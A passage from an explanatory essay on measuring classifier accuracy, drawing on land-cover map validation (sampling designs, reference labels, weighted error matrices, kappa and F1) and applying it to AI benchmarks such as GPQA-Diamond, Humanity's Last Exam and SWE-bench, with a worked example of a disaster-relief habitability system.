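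The largest gap was 0.20, in a Slovenian region where the simulated teams favoured large parcels. That is not typical, because Zaytar and colleagues chose regions where they expected large gaps. In Osnabrück, Germany, no collection practice produced a gap above about 0.03. Staying near roads, the textbook example of a biased sample, made almost no difference in any of the five regions. A biased sample is misleading only if the system performs differently on the cases the sample leaves out, and an evaluator usually can't know this without checking some of those cases.

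They also tried a common precaution, training and testing the classifier on separate blocks of land 5 kilometres wide. In the Slovenian region, this still overstated macro-F1 by 0.18 because the test parcels still came from the same favoured places. Similarly, when an AI developer removes training examples from a benchmark, it becomes a fairer test of the questions it contains but no more representative of other questions.

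### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

AI benchmarks are rarely probability samples. Their makers often take cases from existing datasets, as Bean and colleagues found, or write questions until they have enough. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that a benchmark score can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

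The two estimates are often nearly identical, but their uncertainty differs. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 160 of 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy is 80%, give or take 5.5 points, because another 200 questions of the same kind might have been easier or harder.

Most models' answers vary from run to run. With n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the estimate is roughly

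- W / (nk) for benchmark accuracy,
- B / n + W / (nk) for generalized accuracy,

where W is the average variance between runs of the same question and B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of answering correctly. More runs shrink only the terms with k in them. An evaluator who wants a precise generalized accuracy eventually needs more questions.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, reports that some pairs of the 22 models tested differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could correctly report that one model in such a pair did better on GPQA-Diamond, but the data don't establish that it is better at questions of that kind. Evaluators commonly compute the margin of error from the spread of the scores and the number of questions, which works for generalized accuracy but gives too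 wide a margin for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also fitted a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that is common in other fields. In its simplest form it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d,

where p is the chance that a given AI model answers a given question correctly, a is that model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The regression treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. It produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower margins, in exchange for more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data.

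The regression also estimates how hard each question is. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, but the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the models' results. An evaluator who formed strata from such ratings would therefore gain little precision. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Their results varied less between runs but more between questions on "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, than on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Extra questions would therefore help more with "Penguins in a Table", and extra runs would help more with "Formal Fallacies".

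None of this turns a convenience sample into a random one. The margin on generalized accuracy accounts for the chance involved in drawing these questions from a larger pool of similar ones, but nobody has listed that pool, and it may not resemble the work a buyer has in mind. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST now runs an evaluation programme that hides its test data from developers. Hiding the questions keeps them out of training data but doesn't make them representative.

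### When there is no list of cases

Requests to a general-purpose assistant are harder to sample than locations on a map. A region has a boundary, but nobody can list the requests that people will send, and people change what they ask as the system improves. This problem is serious for a system that nobody has used yet, but less serious for one already in use, because a sampling frame doesn't have to be a list drawn up in advance.

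The operator of a system can select each request with a probability of, say, 1 in 1,000 as it arrives. Every request then has a known chance of selection, including odd ones that no benchmark writer would have thought of. But these *usage logs* have gaps. Privacy rules may exclude some conversations. If people have stopped asking for things the old version did badly, the log will contain few of the requests that a better version would attract. The log is also a poor guide to misuse, because an attacker looks for the rare request that works.

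An organisation without logs can declare which tasks it will permit the system to do, estimate how common each will be, and sample cases within each task. The estimates may be wrong, but if the evaluator reports accuracy separately for each task, anyone can redo the weighting later. If habitability judgments turn out to be 30% of the storm system's answers instead of 10%, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 60%, or 86.6%.

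A third approach is *model-based inference*, in which the evaluator assumes a statistical relationship between the tested cases and the rest. Zaytar and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish their labelled parcels from parcels drawn at random from the whole region. They weighted each labelled parcel by (1 − q)/q, where q is the classifier's probability that the parcel belongs to the labelled set, so the kinds of parcel that field teams rarely visited count for more. The method needs satellite data for the rest of the region but no further labels. Under the worst collection practice in each European region, weighting reduced the largest average error from 0.18 to 0.07. But intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in only 85% of those worst-case runs.

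The method was much less reliable on real data from Kenya. Researchers had collected labels with helmet-mounted cameras while travelling along roads. Each photo supplied a "crop" label for the field in view and a "non-crop" label for the spot where the camera was, so every non-crop label marked a piece of road. Trees, which cover 44% of the region, were underrepresented. The classifier scored 0.93 on labels held back from training, but the weighted estimate for the whole region was 0.61, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82.

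Zaytar and colleagues also report the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision. For this dataset's 2,478 labels, it was 20. The estimate of 0.61 is good evidence that 0.93 was too high, but weak evidence about the true figure. Weighting also can't correct for conditions that have no labels. Similarly, if the relief agency had never tested its system on a paper claim, it couldn't use a statistical model to find out how the system handles them.

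The remaining option is to narrow the claim. Tyukavina and colleagues allow an assessor without a full probability sample to restrict the population to places that could have been selected, though they consider this less satisfactory. Rolf (2023), in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, similarly advises researchers with inadequate data to explain which kinds of performance they cannot evaluate, and to distinguish estimates of accuracy from signs that a model might be useful. The agency could report that its results apply only to claims filed online. It would then have to use the system only for those claims and send paper claims to a caseworker.

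## Establish the right answers

The agency has drawn 200 habitability judgments to check and must now find out whether each home was habitable. Having clerks reread the claim files is the cheapest way, but the clerks would be relying on the same files the system used. If nobody photographed a cracked foundation, the clerks will miss it as the system did, and the evaluator will count the system's wrong answer as correct because the clerks gave the same one.

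Tyukavina and colleagues accept two ways to get reference labels better than the map's. The assessor can use a better source, such as a field visit or a sharper image, or can study the same satellite image the classifier used, since a person who looks closely at one pixel usually labels it more accurately than software that labels all of them. In the agency's case, closer study of the same files won't reveal the foundation, so inspectors need to visit the homes.

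### Written rules

The response design should be a manual for labellers, with typical cases and instructions for uncertain ones. Without a rule for what counts as habitable, two inspectors can disagree about the same house only because one of them thinks a home without electricity is habitable. The rule should also give the date on which the house's condition is to be judged, because an inspector who arrives in March may find a sound roof that the owner repaired after filing the claim in January.

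Even a clear rule leaves borderline cases. Suppose a map assigns each 30-metre pixel to the class that covers most of it. An interpreter can label a dozen points inside the pixel and count how many fall in each class, which is enough if the pixel is nearly all grass. If it is 51% grass and 49% crops, the count can easily give the wrong class even though every point has the right label. Radoux, Waldner and Bogaert (2019) call this an estimation error in *How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data*. They simulated a procedure in which interpreters keep adding points until they can be confident about the pixel's class. It cut the labelling work by 50% to 75%, because obvious pixels needed few points. The agency could send one inspector to homes that are plainly intact or plainly destroyed, and more than one to the rest.

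The rules must also define what counts as agreement. Radoux and colleagues used a detailed map of Wallonia, in Belgium, that was 85% accurate at 1,000 checked points. Tolerating position errors of less than 5 metres raised its measured accuracy to 93%. AI graders raise the same problem when they accept "4" but reject "$4.00". Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, as a public leaderboard graded them. About 30 were invalid, and in over 90% of these the fault was in the grading, not in the question or the answer key.

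### How often interpreters disagree

In a 2004 study by Powell and colleagues, five trained interpreters labelled 790 pixels in Brazil using only five land-cover classes and disagreed on about 30% of the pixels. Most of the disagreements concerned mixed or transitional land.

*Quality control and assessment of interpreter consistency* (Pengra, Stehman and colleagues, 2019) reports that interpreters in a US national monitoring programme agreed on 88% of labels overall, but agreement was 94% for water and 46% for disturbed land. An overall agreement rate can mislead in the same way as a headline score, because the common and easy classes dominate it. An AI evaluator who reports that graders agreed 88% of the time should give the rate for inferential judgments separately.

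Knowing how often people agree with each other also helps readers interpret a score. The programme's land-cover map matched the reference labels 82.5% of the time (Pengra, Stehman and colleagues, 2020, *Land Change Monitoring, Assessment, and Projection (LCMAP) Version 1.0 Annual Land Cover*). That is 17.5 percentage points below a perfect score, but only about 5.5 points below the 88% agreement between trained people. This doesn't show that the map is nearly as good as an interpreter, because the map and the reference may both be wrong in some of the places where they match.

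Interpreters vary widely in accuracy. Radoux and colleagues put their typical accuracy at around 80%, and cite a study in which it ranged from 11% to 100%. Fieldwork experience was not strongly related to skill at reading images from above, so the agency would do better to test its inspectors on homes whose condition is known than to choose them by years of service. Training can reduce mistakes that come from misreading the evidence. Other mistakes happen when attention lapses after hours of monotonous work, and a second labeller will catch many of those.

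With two or more labellers, an evaluator can take a majority vote. If three people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. But three clerks who read the same incomplete file will tend to be wrong about the same homes, and if they all make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90% of the time.

Many map assessors prefer consensus labels. Interpreters first label every place independently, then discuss the ones they disagree on until they agree. They label independently first because interpreters who start by talking may adopt the most confident person's opinion. An agency that can't afford to send two inspectors to every home can send a second one to a random subsample, which is enough to estimate how much the results depend on who did the inspecting.

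### Keeping the doubtful cases

Labellers should also record how sure they are. MRLC's *NLCD Reference & Validation* explains that the US national land-cover programme keeps two labels for each of 8,360 reference plots: a primary label for the most likely class and an alternate label for one that "could be" right. Assessors can then have the doubtful plots checked again and test how much their results depend on those plots.

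Tyukavina and colleagues advise against dropping doubtful cases, even though a reference answer that nobody trusts seems a poor basis for scoring. Suppose the inspectors are unsure about 40 of the 200 homes. The system matches their best judgment on 16 of these and on 104 of the other 160, so it scores 120 out of 200, or 60%. Dropping the doubtful homes would raise its score to 65%, but only by removing the hardest judgments, which the system would still have to make in use.

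Tyukavina and colleagues also warn against using alternate labels to reduce the number of apparent errors. For a yes-or-no judgment such as habitability, accepting either label would make every answer to a doubtful case correct. It is better to score answers against the primary label and report separately how often the alternate would have changed the result.

### Why more labels do not cure bias

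Checking more cases reduces random error, but it doesn't correct errors in the reference. Suppose a system is correct for 90% of homes, and the clerks who check it are correct 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent of the system's, the two will agree when both are right (0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%) or both are wrong (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%). The system's expected score is 86%, four points too low, however many homes the clerks check.

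If inspectors were 99% accurate, the expected score would be 89.2%. The table compares 100 of their visits with 10,000 checks by the clerks. The last column is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and chance error by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Reference | Bias | Typical error from chance | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 homes, labels 95% accurate | −4.0 points | 0.3 points | 4.0 points |
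| 100 homes, labels 99% accurate | −0.8 points | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |

*About the Pitfall of Erroneous Validation Data* (Radoux and Bogaert, 2020) reports the same result for simulated maps, where 100 sites labelled at 99% accuracy gave a better estimate of overall accuracy than 10,000 labelled at 95%. This holds only if the map or system is fairly good. The agency's original system is right on only 60% of homes, so the clerks' mistakes would nearly cancel out. They would mark some of its right answers as wrong and almost as many of its wrong answers as right, for an expected score of 59%. For that system, 10,000 of the clerks' checks would give a better estimate than 100 careful ones.

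Reference errors that bias overall accuracy only slightly can also bias the accuracy for a single class by more. Tyukavina and colleagues cite a calculation by Foody for a class that covers a fifth of a region. A map that finds 90% of the class appears to find only 76% of it when the reference is 95% accurate. This happens because the reference wrongly assigns some other land to the class, and the assessment counts that land as missed when the map correctly leaves it out.

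Once errors in the reference labels bias the score by more than the margin of error, Tyukavina and colleagues recommend putting the remaining effort into better labels. To measure this bias, the evaluator needs a subset of cases with nearly perfect reference answers, and can also use that subset to correct the score from the larger sample.

### When the system and the reference share errors

Reference errors that are independent of a system's errors usually make a good system look worse than it is. When a system makes the same errors as the reference, it looks better than it is and can beat a better system in a comparison.

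Radoux and Bogaert made six maps of a virtual landscape whose true land cover they knew, with different numbers of errors in the maps. They scored the maps against imperfect references. In some references, the errors were unrelated to the maps. To make the others, they copied one particular map's wrong labels at half the points it had mislabeled and left every other label correct.

| Map | True accuracy | Score, independent errors | Score, errors shared with map 1 | Score, errors shared with map 6 |
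|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.2% | 89.8% | 77.3% |
| 2 | 80.8% | 73.1% | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| 4 | 92.0% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 89.4% |
| 6 | 93.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 96.7% |

When the reference's errors were independent, every map lost about 8 or 9 points and the order stayed the same. When the reference shared map 1's errors, map 1 ranked first even though it was the worst, nearly 6 points ahead of a map that was really more than 13 points better. Each of the six maps ranked first when the reference shared that map's errors. The reference that put map 1 first was about 90% accurate, no worse than the independent one in the table, so no one could have detected the problem from its accuracy alone.

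The agency could easily create such a reference by accident if, to save time, it asked clerks to correct the system's judgments instead of writing their own. If the clerks miss half of its mistakes, the system will score 80% instead of 60%. This is why interpreters should not see the answer they are checking.

Tyukavina and colleagues rate an assessment's independence from one to three stars. An assessment gets one star if the map makers test the map on examples set aside from their training data. Those examples probably share the errors the classifier learned from. An assessment gets two stars if the reference sample is separate and the interpreters don't know the map's labels. It gets three if it meets those conditions and a different organisation carries it out. An AI company that tests its own model with blinded graders and new cases would earn two stars.

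Tyukavina and colleagues also advise against generating reference labels automatically. In AI evaluation, the obvious danger is having a language model draft the answer key for another model from the same developer, since the two may have learned the same mistakes.

A published answer key can lose its independence if a model later trains on it. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, a model must fix a real problem in open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software might have added this parameter. An equally skilled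 model with no memory of that release would probably have failed.

### The answer keys of AI benchmarks

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects, written by outside experts. Question writers had to show that leading AI models got their questions wrong. Reviewers did not have to verify the full explanation of an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

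The first of these rules tends to keep questions with faulty keys. Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The rule removes those 855 sound questions and leaves 95. But a model that correctly answers one of the 50 faulty questions won't match the key, so nearly all of them stay in. Faulty questions therefore rise from 5% of the drafts to about a third of the exam.

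FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. The LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes its finding that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed literature. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Scientists have only made five atoms of it, and it is predicted to be a solid. But conflicting evidence doesn't always prove a key wrong. Another answer was that adult snakeflies have been recorded feeding on nectar. FutureHouse could find no such record, but allowed that one might exist.

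In checks that Phan and colleagues ran in response, experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how the two audits decided that a question was bad. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound question in ten, a rule that lets any one of three reviewers flag a question will flag 27% of the sound ones. An audit needs a response design as much as the benchmark does, and question writers need a chance to defend their answers.

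Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, several AI models attempted it repeatedly, and in-house reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that were faulty but repairable, and another group of experts decided the final versions, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain. Some of the revised questions already had the right answer and needed changes only to the explanation, which does not affect scoring.

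On the corrected exam, seven models scored between about 8 and 12 points higher than before. The reviewers knew what the models had answered and may sometimes have changed the answer key to match a mistake the models shared, which could account for some of the rise. Zhai and colleagues also work at Alibaba, whose own models were among those tested. I doubt this explains much of the rise, because experts had the final say and some of the old answers were clearly wrong. But the evidence would be stronger if the reviewers hadn't seen the models' answers.

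Even when software tests determine the score, someone has to judge whether the tests check for the right thing. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI later had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests called a function by a name that the task description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

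That 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. Impossible problems are overrepresented in such a group, so the figure is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 or so faulty problems make up 16% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, and judged 249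 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. If one in ten of those is also broken, the engineers' figure rises from 34% to 40%. The reviewers could have estimated how many broken tasks the filter missed by checking a random sample of those it passed.

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be deserved, because some tests are broken only in that they check too little, and a complete solution will still pass them. But an incomplete solution can pass them just as easily, so a pass is poor evidence that the solution was right. The model's pass rate on the sound tasks alone could be anything from 72%, if it passed every broken task, to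 100%. Even passing a sound test doesn't establish that a project's maintainers would accept the code.

### When experts disagree for good reason

People can disagree about the right answer even when they are careful and the rules are clear. The Stanford researchers had a native speaker review ThaiExam, a benchmark built from Thai examinations, and found reasoning questions that depended on cultural norms and had no single right answer. Phan and colleagues point out that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. In such cases, an answer key with one answer per question records only the opinion of the expert who wrote it.

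The evaluator can report the spread of expert answers instead. If ten inspectors visit a house and six call it habitable, a system that calls it uninhabitable agrees with the other four. Even the best single answer would match a randomly chosen inspector only 60% of the time. A report can show how often the system agrees with an inspector next to how often inspectors agree with each other, and give separate results for the cases on which they were unanimous. If the system gives probabilities, the evaluator can also check whether they reflect the inspectors' disagreement. For this house, the system should not assign 99% probability to either answer.

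Later events sometimes show whether the system was right. The agency could wait six months and see which homes an engineer has condemned, but it may have replaced the system by then. Outcomes can also depend on the decision itself. A family that is refused aid may stay in a dangerous house because it has nowhere else to go, which would make a wrong verdict of "habitable" look correct. The agency can avoid that problem by sending engineers to a random sample of homes, whatever the system decided.

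If neither experts nor events can settle a case, the report should count it as unsettled. Zhai and colleagues did this with their 689 uncertain questions, and recorded why each was uncertain and what expertise would resolve it. Among the questions that failed their first check, uncertainty was most common in physics, engineering and the humanities. Leaving out the uncertain questions would have shifted the exam towards subjects whose answers are easier to verify, such as mathematics.

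### When a flawed key still ranks systems fairly

Errors in an answer key can leave rankings unchanged, as the independent errors did in the map simulation. The corrections to HLE raised all seven models' scores but hardly changed their order. The gaps between scores changed more, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinking from 7 points to 5. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

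Rankings become fragile when most systems have nearly perfect scores, because errors in the answer key may account for most of the remaining failures. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K, which has 88 known faulty questions, but second after researchers revised the benchmark. Grading errors can also favour some systems over others. If a grader rejects "$4.00", a model that writes out the cents loses marks on every question about money.

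The Stanford group uses the pattern of results to find faulty questions. If models that do well overall tend to fail a question that weaker models pass, an expert should check the answer key. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. The method will miss a wrong answer in the key if all the models give that same answer, and it may flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest. When comparing systems, the evaluator can also rescore them using only the cases whose reference answers are beyond doubt. If their order changes, the evaluator should find out, before publishing a ranking, whether the key or the difficulty of the remaining cases caused the change.

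## Build and read the error matrix

Once every sampled case has a reference answer, the assessor can fill in the error matrix, but should usually not calculate accuracies from the raw counts yet. A sample designed to include extra rare cases gives the matrix the wrong proportions.

### From sample counts to proportions

Olofsson and colleagues work through a hypothetical map of forest change between 2000 and 2010. It covers 900,000 hectares in 10 million pixels. The assessors draw 75 pixels at random from each of the two rare classes, 165 from stable forest and 325 from stable non-forest. Three analysts then label all 640 pixels from satellite images.

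| Map label | Reference: deforestation | Reference: forest gain | Reference: stable forest | Reference: stable non-forest | Pixels sampled | Share of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deforestation** | 66 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 75 | 2.0% |
| **Forest gain** | 0 | 55 | 8 | 12 | 75 | 1.5% |
| **Stable forest** | 1 | 0 | 153 | 11 | 165 | 32.0% |
| **Stable non-forest** | 2 | 1 | 9 | 313 | 325 | 64.5% |

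The first column contains 69 pixels that really lost their forest, and the map labels 66 of them as deforestation. The sampled pixels represent different amounts of land, so the producer's accuracy isn't simply 66 out of 69, or 96%. Each pixel sampled from the deforestation class represents about 2,700 map pixels, while each one from stable non-forest represents about 19,800. The three deforestation pixels that the map missed are all in the large stable classes, so each should count about seven times as much as one that the map found.

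The formula for each cell makes this correction:

pᵢⱼ = Wᵢ × nᵢⱼ / nᵢ,

where Wᵢ is the share of the map labelled as class i, nᵢ is the number of pixels sampled from that class, and nᵢⱼ is how many of them have reference label j. Two of the 325 pixels from stable non-forest turned out to be deforestation, so that cell represents 64.5% × 2/325, or 0.40% of the region. The same calculation for every cell gives this matrix, in percentages of the region:

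| Map label | Reference: deforestation | Reference: forest gain | Reference: stable forest | Reference: stable non-forest | Total | User's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deforestation** | 1.76 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 2.00 | 88% |
| **Forest gain** | 0 | 1.10 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.50 | 73% |
| **Stable forest** | 0.19 | 0 | 29.67 | 2.13 | 32.00 | 93% |
| **Stable non-forest** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 62.12 | 64.50 | 96% |
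| **Total** | 2.35 | 1.30 | 31.75 | 64.60 | 100 | |
| **Producer's accuracy** | 75% | 85% | 93% | 96% | | |

The diagonal adds up to an overall accuracy of 94.7%. User's accuracy for deforestation is 1.76/2.00, or 88%, and producer's accuracy is 1.76/2.35, or 75%. The map therefore misses about a quarter of the deforestation, not the 4% calculated from the raw counts.

The standard error of overall accuracy is

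SE = √( Σ Wᵢ² Uᵢ(1 − Uᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1) ),

where Uᵢ is the user's accuracy of class i. Here it is 0.94 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 points. The margin for the producer's accuracy of deforestation is 21 points, because that estimate depends so heavily on three pixels. If the analysts had found one missed pixel in stable non-forest instead of two, the estimate would have been 82%. The same 640 pixels give a precise headline score and only a rough idea of how much deforestation the map finds.

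Readers can often spot an unweighted error matrix. Stehman and Foody show a matrix with four land-cover classes and exactly 25 pixels in each row. Four classes are hardly ever equally common, so these are almost certainly raw counts from a stratified sample. One class covers 60% of the map and another 5%. Weighting raises the producer's accuracy of the common class from 70% to 91% and lowers that of the rare class from 73% to 43%. User's accuracy stays the same because each figure comes from a single row.

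### Estimating totals from the reference sample

The forest matrix contains two figures for the amount of deforestation. The row total, 2.00% of the region or 18,000 hectares, comes from counting the pixels that the map labels as deforestation. The column total is 2.35%, or 21,158 hectares, plus or minus 6,158 hectares.

Olofsson and colleagues recommend the second figure because errors in the map bias the first. The 18,000 mapped hectares include 2,160 that did not lose their forest and omit about 5,318 that did (18,000 − 2,160 + 5,318 = 21,158). Using the map's classes as strata still narrows the margin of error. But Tyukavina and colleagues discourage the common term "error-adjusted" area because it wrongly suggests that the estimate starts from the map. The estimate comes from the reference labels, and assessors could produce one without a map.

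The two totals can also agree when a map is poor. If a map wrongly adds as much deforestation as it misses, its total will be right even though many of the locations are wrong.

Counting pixels may sometimes give a better estimate than the sample, especially if the sample is small or the reference labels are unreliable. Stehman and Foody suggest comparing the two methods by their combined error from bias and chance. In the forest example, the standard error of the sample's estimate is about 3,140 hectares, and the map differs from that estimate by about 3,160, so neither method is clearly better. The map's figure also falls within the sample's interval of 15,000 to about 27,300 hectares. The sample's advantage is its margin of error, since someone who only counts pixels cannot tell how far off the total is.

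### The matrix for the storm judgments

The relief agency's system was right about 600 of 1,000 homes. Suppose again that we know the right answer for every home, and that 200 are uninhabitable.

| | Really uninhabitable | Really habitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System: uninhabitable** | 120 | 320 | 440 |
| **System: habitable** | 80 | 480 | 560 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

These counts cover the whole population, so they need no weighting. Producer's accuracy for uninhabitable homes is 120/200, or 60%, so the agency would refuse aid to 80 of the 200 households that need it. User's accuracy is 120/440, or 27%, so nearly three-quarters of the homes the system flags are fit to live in. If a system called every home habitable, no household would get aid, but the system would be right about 800 homes and its overall accuracy would be 80%, 20 points higher than the real system's.

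The agency would also rent too many temporary homes if it relied on the number of homes the system flagged, renting 440 for 200 households. A modest random sample would prevent this. If inspectors visited 100 of the flagged homes and 100 of the others, they would find about 27 uninhabitable homes in the first group and 14 in the second. Weighting these rates by each group's share of all homes gives 0.44 × 27% + 0.56 × 14% = 19.7%, or 197 homes.

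### How user's accuracy changes with prevalence

The prevalence of a class is the share of all cases that belong to it. When a class becomes rarer, user's accuracy falls even if the system is as good as before, as happened with the tea plantations. The formula is

U = θP / (θP + (1 − θ)F),

where θ is the prevalence, P is the producer's accuracy and F is the share of other cases that the system wrongly puts in the class. For the storm system, P is 60% and F is 40%. If the next storm leaves only 5% of homes uninhabitable, user's accuracy will drop from 27% to 7%, although the system will still be right about 60% of homes.

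In *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient in the assessment and comparison*, Foody constructs four matrices for a classifier that correctly labels 90% of the cases in each of two classes. The matrices differ only in class prevalence. The last column gives the kappa coefficient, a once-popular alternative to overall accuracy.

| Prevalence | Overall accuracy | User's accuracy | Kappa |
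|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 90% | 32% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.14 |

An AI misuse filter that did this well on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests would drop from the first row to the last if only 1% of real requests were harmful.

The formula assumes that P and F stay the same, but Foody expects producer's accuracy to vary with prevalence in ordinary mapping work. A milder storm may leave less obvious damage, and the agency's system would then find fewer than 60% of the uninhabitable homes. An evaluator can use the formula to see how much prevalence matters, but should still test the system on cases from the new setting.

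### Why map makers turned against kappa

Remote sensing researchers adopted kappa in the early 1980s, partly because overall accuracy can make a useless map look good. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the overall accuracy and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from the row and column totals. For the storm system, pₑ is 0.44 × 0.20 + 0.56 × 0.80 = 0.536, so kappa is 0.14. For a system that calls every home habitable, kappa is 0. In this case, kappa ranks the two systems more sensibly than overall accuracy does.

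Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, nevertheless concluded that kappa and its variants were "useless, misleading and/or flawed" in every practical application they had seen. One objection is that map users have no reason to care whether a label is right by chance. A hiker who follows the map to a spot labelled "water" and finds water is equally well served whether the classifier was skilful or lucky. Unlike overall accuracy, kappa isn't the probability of anything the hiker will encounter.

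Kappa is also hard to interpret. In Foody's last matrix, a classifier that correctly labels 90% of each class gets 0.14, the same as the storm system, which correctly labels only 60% of each. A reader who sees only the kappa values would think the two were equally good. Foody also calculates that a map with an overall accuracy of 95% can have a kappa anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900. On a popular scale for interpreting kappa, that range runs from "poor" to "almost perfect". He would still allow kappa for measuring how well several interpreters agree, since none of them is assumed to be right.

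Pontius and Millones proposed replacing kappa with two figures that add up to the total error. *Quantity disagreement* is the error from getting the class totals wrong, and *allocation disagreement* is the error from putting the classes in the wrong places. The storm system misclassifies 40% of homes. It flags 440 homes when only 200 are uninhabitable, so quantity disagreement is 24 percentage points. The other 16 points are allocation disagreement, which comes from the 80 uninhabitable homes it misses and 80 habitable ones it flags in their place. This shows a developer that the system's biggest problem is flagging far too many homes.

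Map makers have been slow to take this advice. *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment* (Pontius, Francis and Millones, 2025) examined 200 articles that cited the 2011 paper, whose title includes "Death to Kappa", and found that only half had dropped kappa.

### What F1 hides

Machine-learning researchers often combine user's accuracy (U) and producer's accuracy (P) into the F1 score:

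F1 = 2UP / (U + P).

For uninhabitable homes, the storm system has an F1 of 0.38. A second system that flagged only 92 homes and was right about 55 of them would have the same F1. Its user's accuracy would be 60% and its producer's accuracy 28%, almost the reverse of the first system's figures. It would wrongly flag 37 homes instead of 320, but it would miss 145 uninhabitable homes instead of 80. An agency with little money and an agency worried about collapsing roofs would probably choose different systems, but neither could base that choice on F1 because both systems have the same score.

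F1 also depends on which class the evaluator treats as the target. The first system's F1 for habitable homes is 0.71. A system that labels every home habitable gets 0.89, so an evaluator who picks the wrong target class will again prefer the useless system.

Stehman and Foody think a combined measure is reasonable when two analysts label the same pixels, because it doesn't matter which analyst we call the first. A map and its reference are not interchangeable. Stehman and Foody accept combined measures only if the separate figures appear alongside them.

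### Weighting errors by their cost

Overall accuracy weights every error equally. Tyukavina and colleagues note that assessors may want to give some errors more weight, and that different users of a map need to avoid different errors. A government that sends police to stop illegal logging wants few false detections, because each one wastes a trip. Someone who uses the map to decide where to look more closely wants few omissions.

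If cᵢⱼ is the penalty for giving label i to a case that belongs to class j, and correct answers have a penalty of zero, the average penalty per case is Σ cᵢⱼpᵢⱼ. In the storm example, we can set the penalty at 1 for a false alarm and r for a missed uninhabitable home. The table gives the total penalty for 1,000 homes.

| Policy | Missed | False alarms | Cost if r = 1 | Cost if r = 5 | Cost if r = 10 |
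|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 80 | 320 | 400 | 720 | 1,120 |
| Second system | 145 | 37 | 182 | 762 | 1,487 |
| Aid for nobody | 200 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Aid for everyone | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

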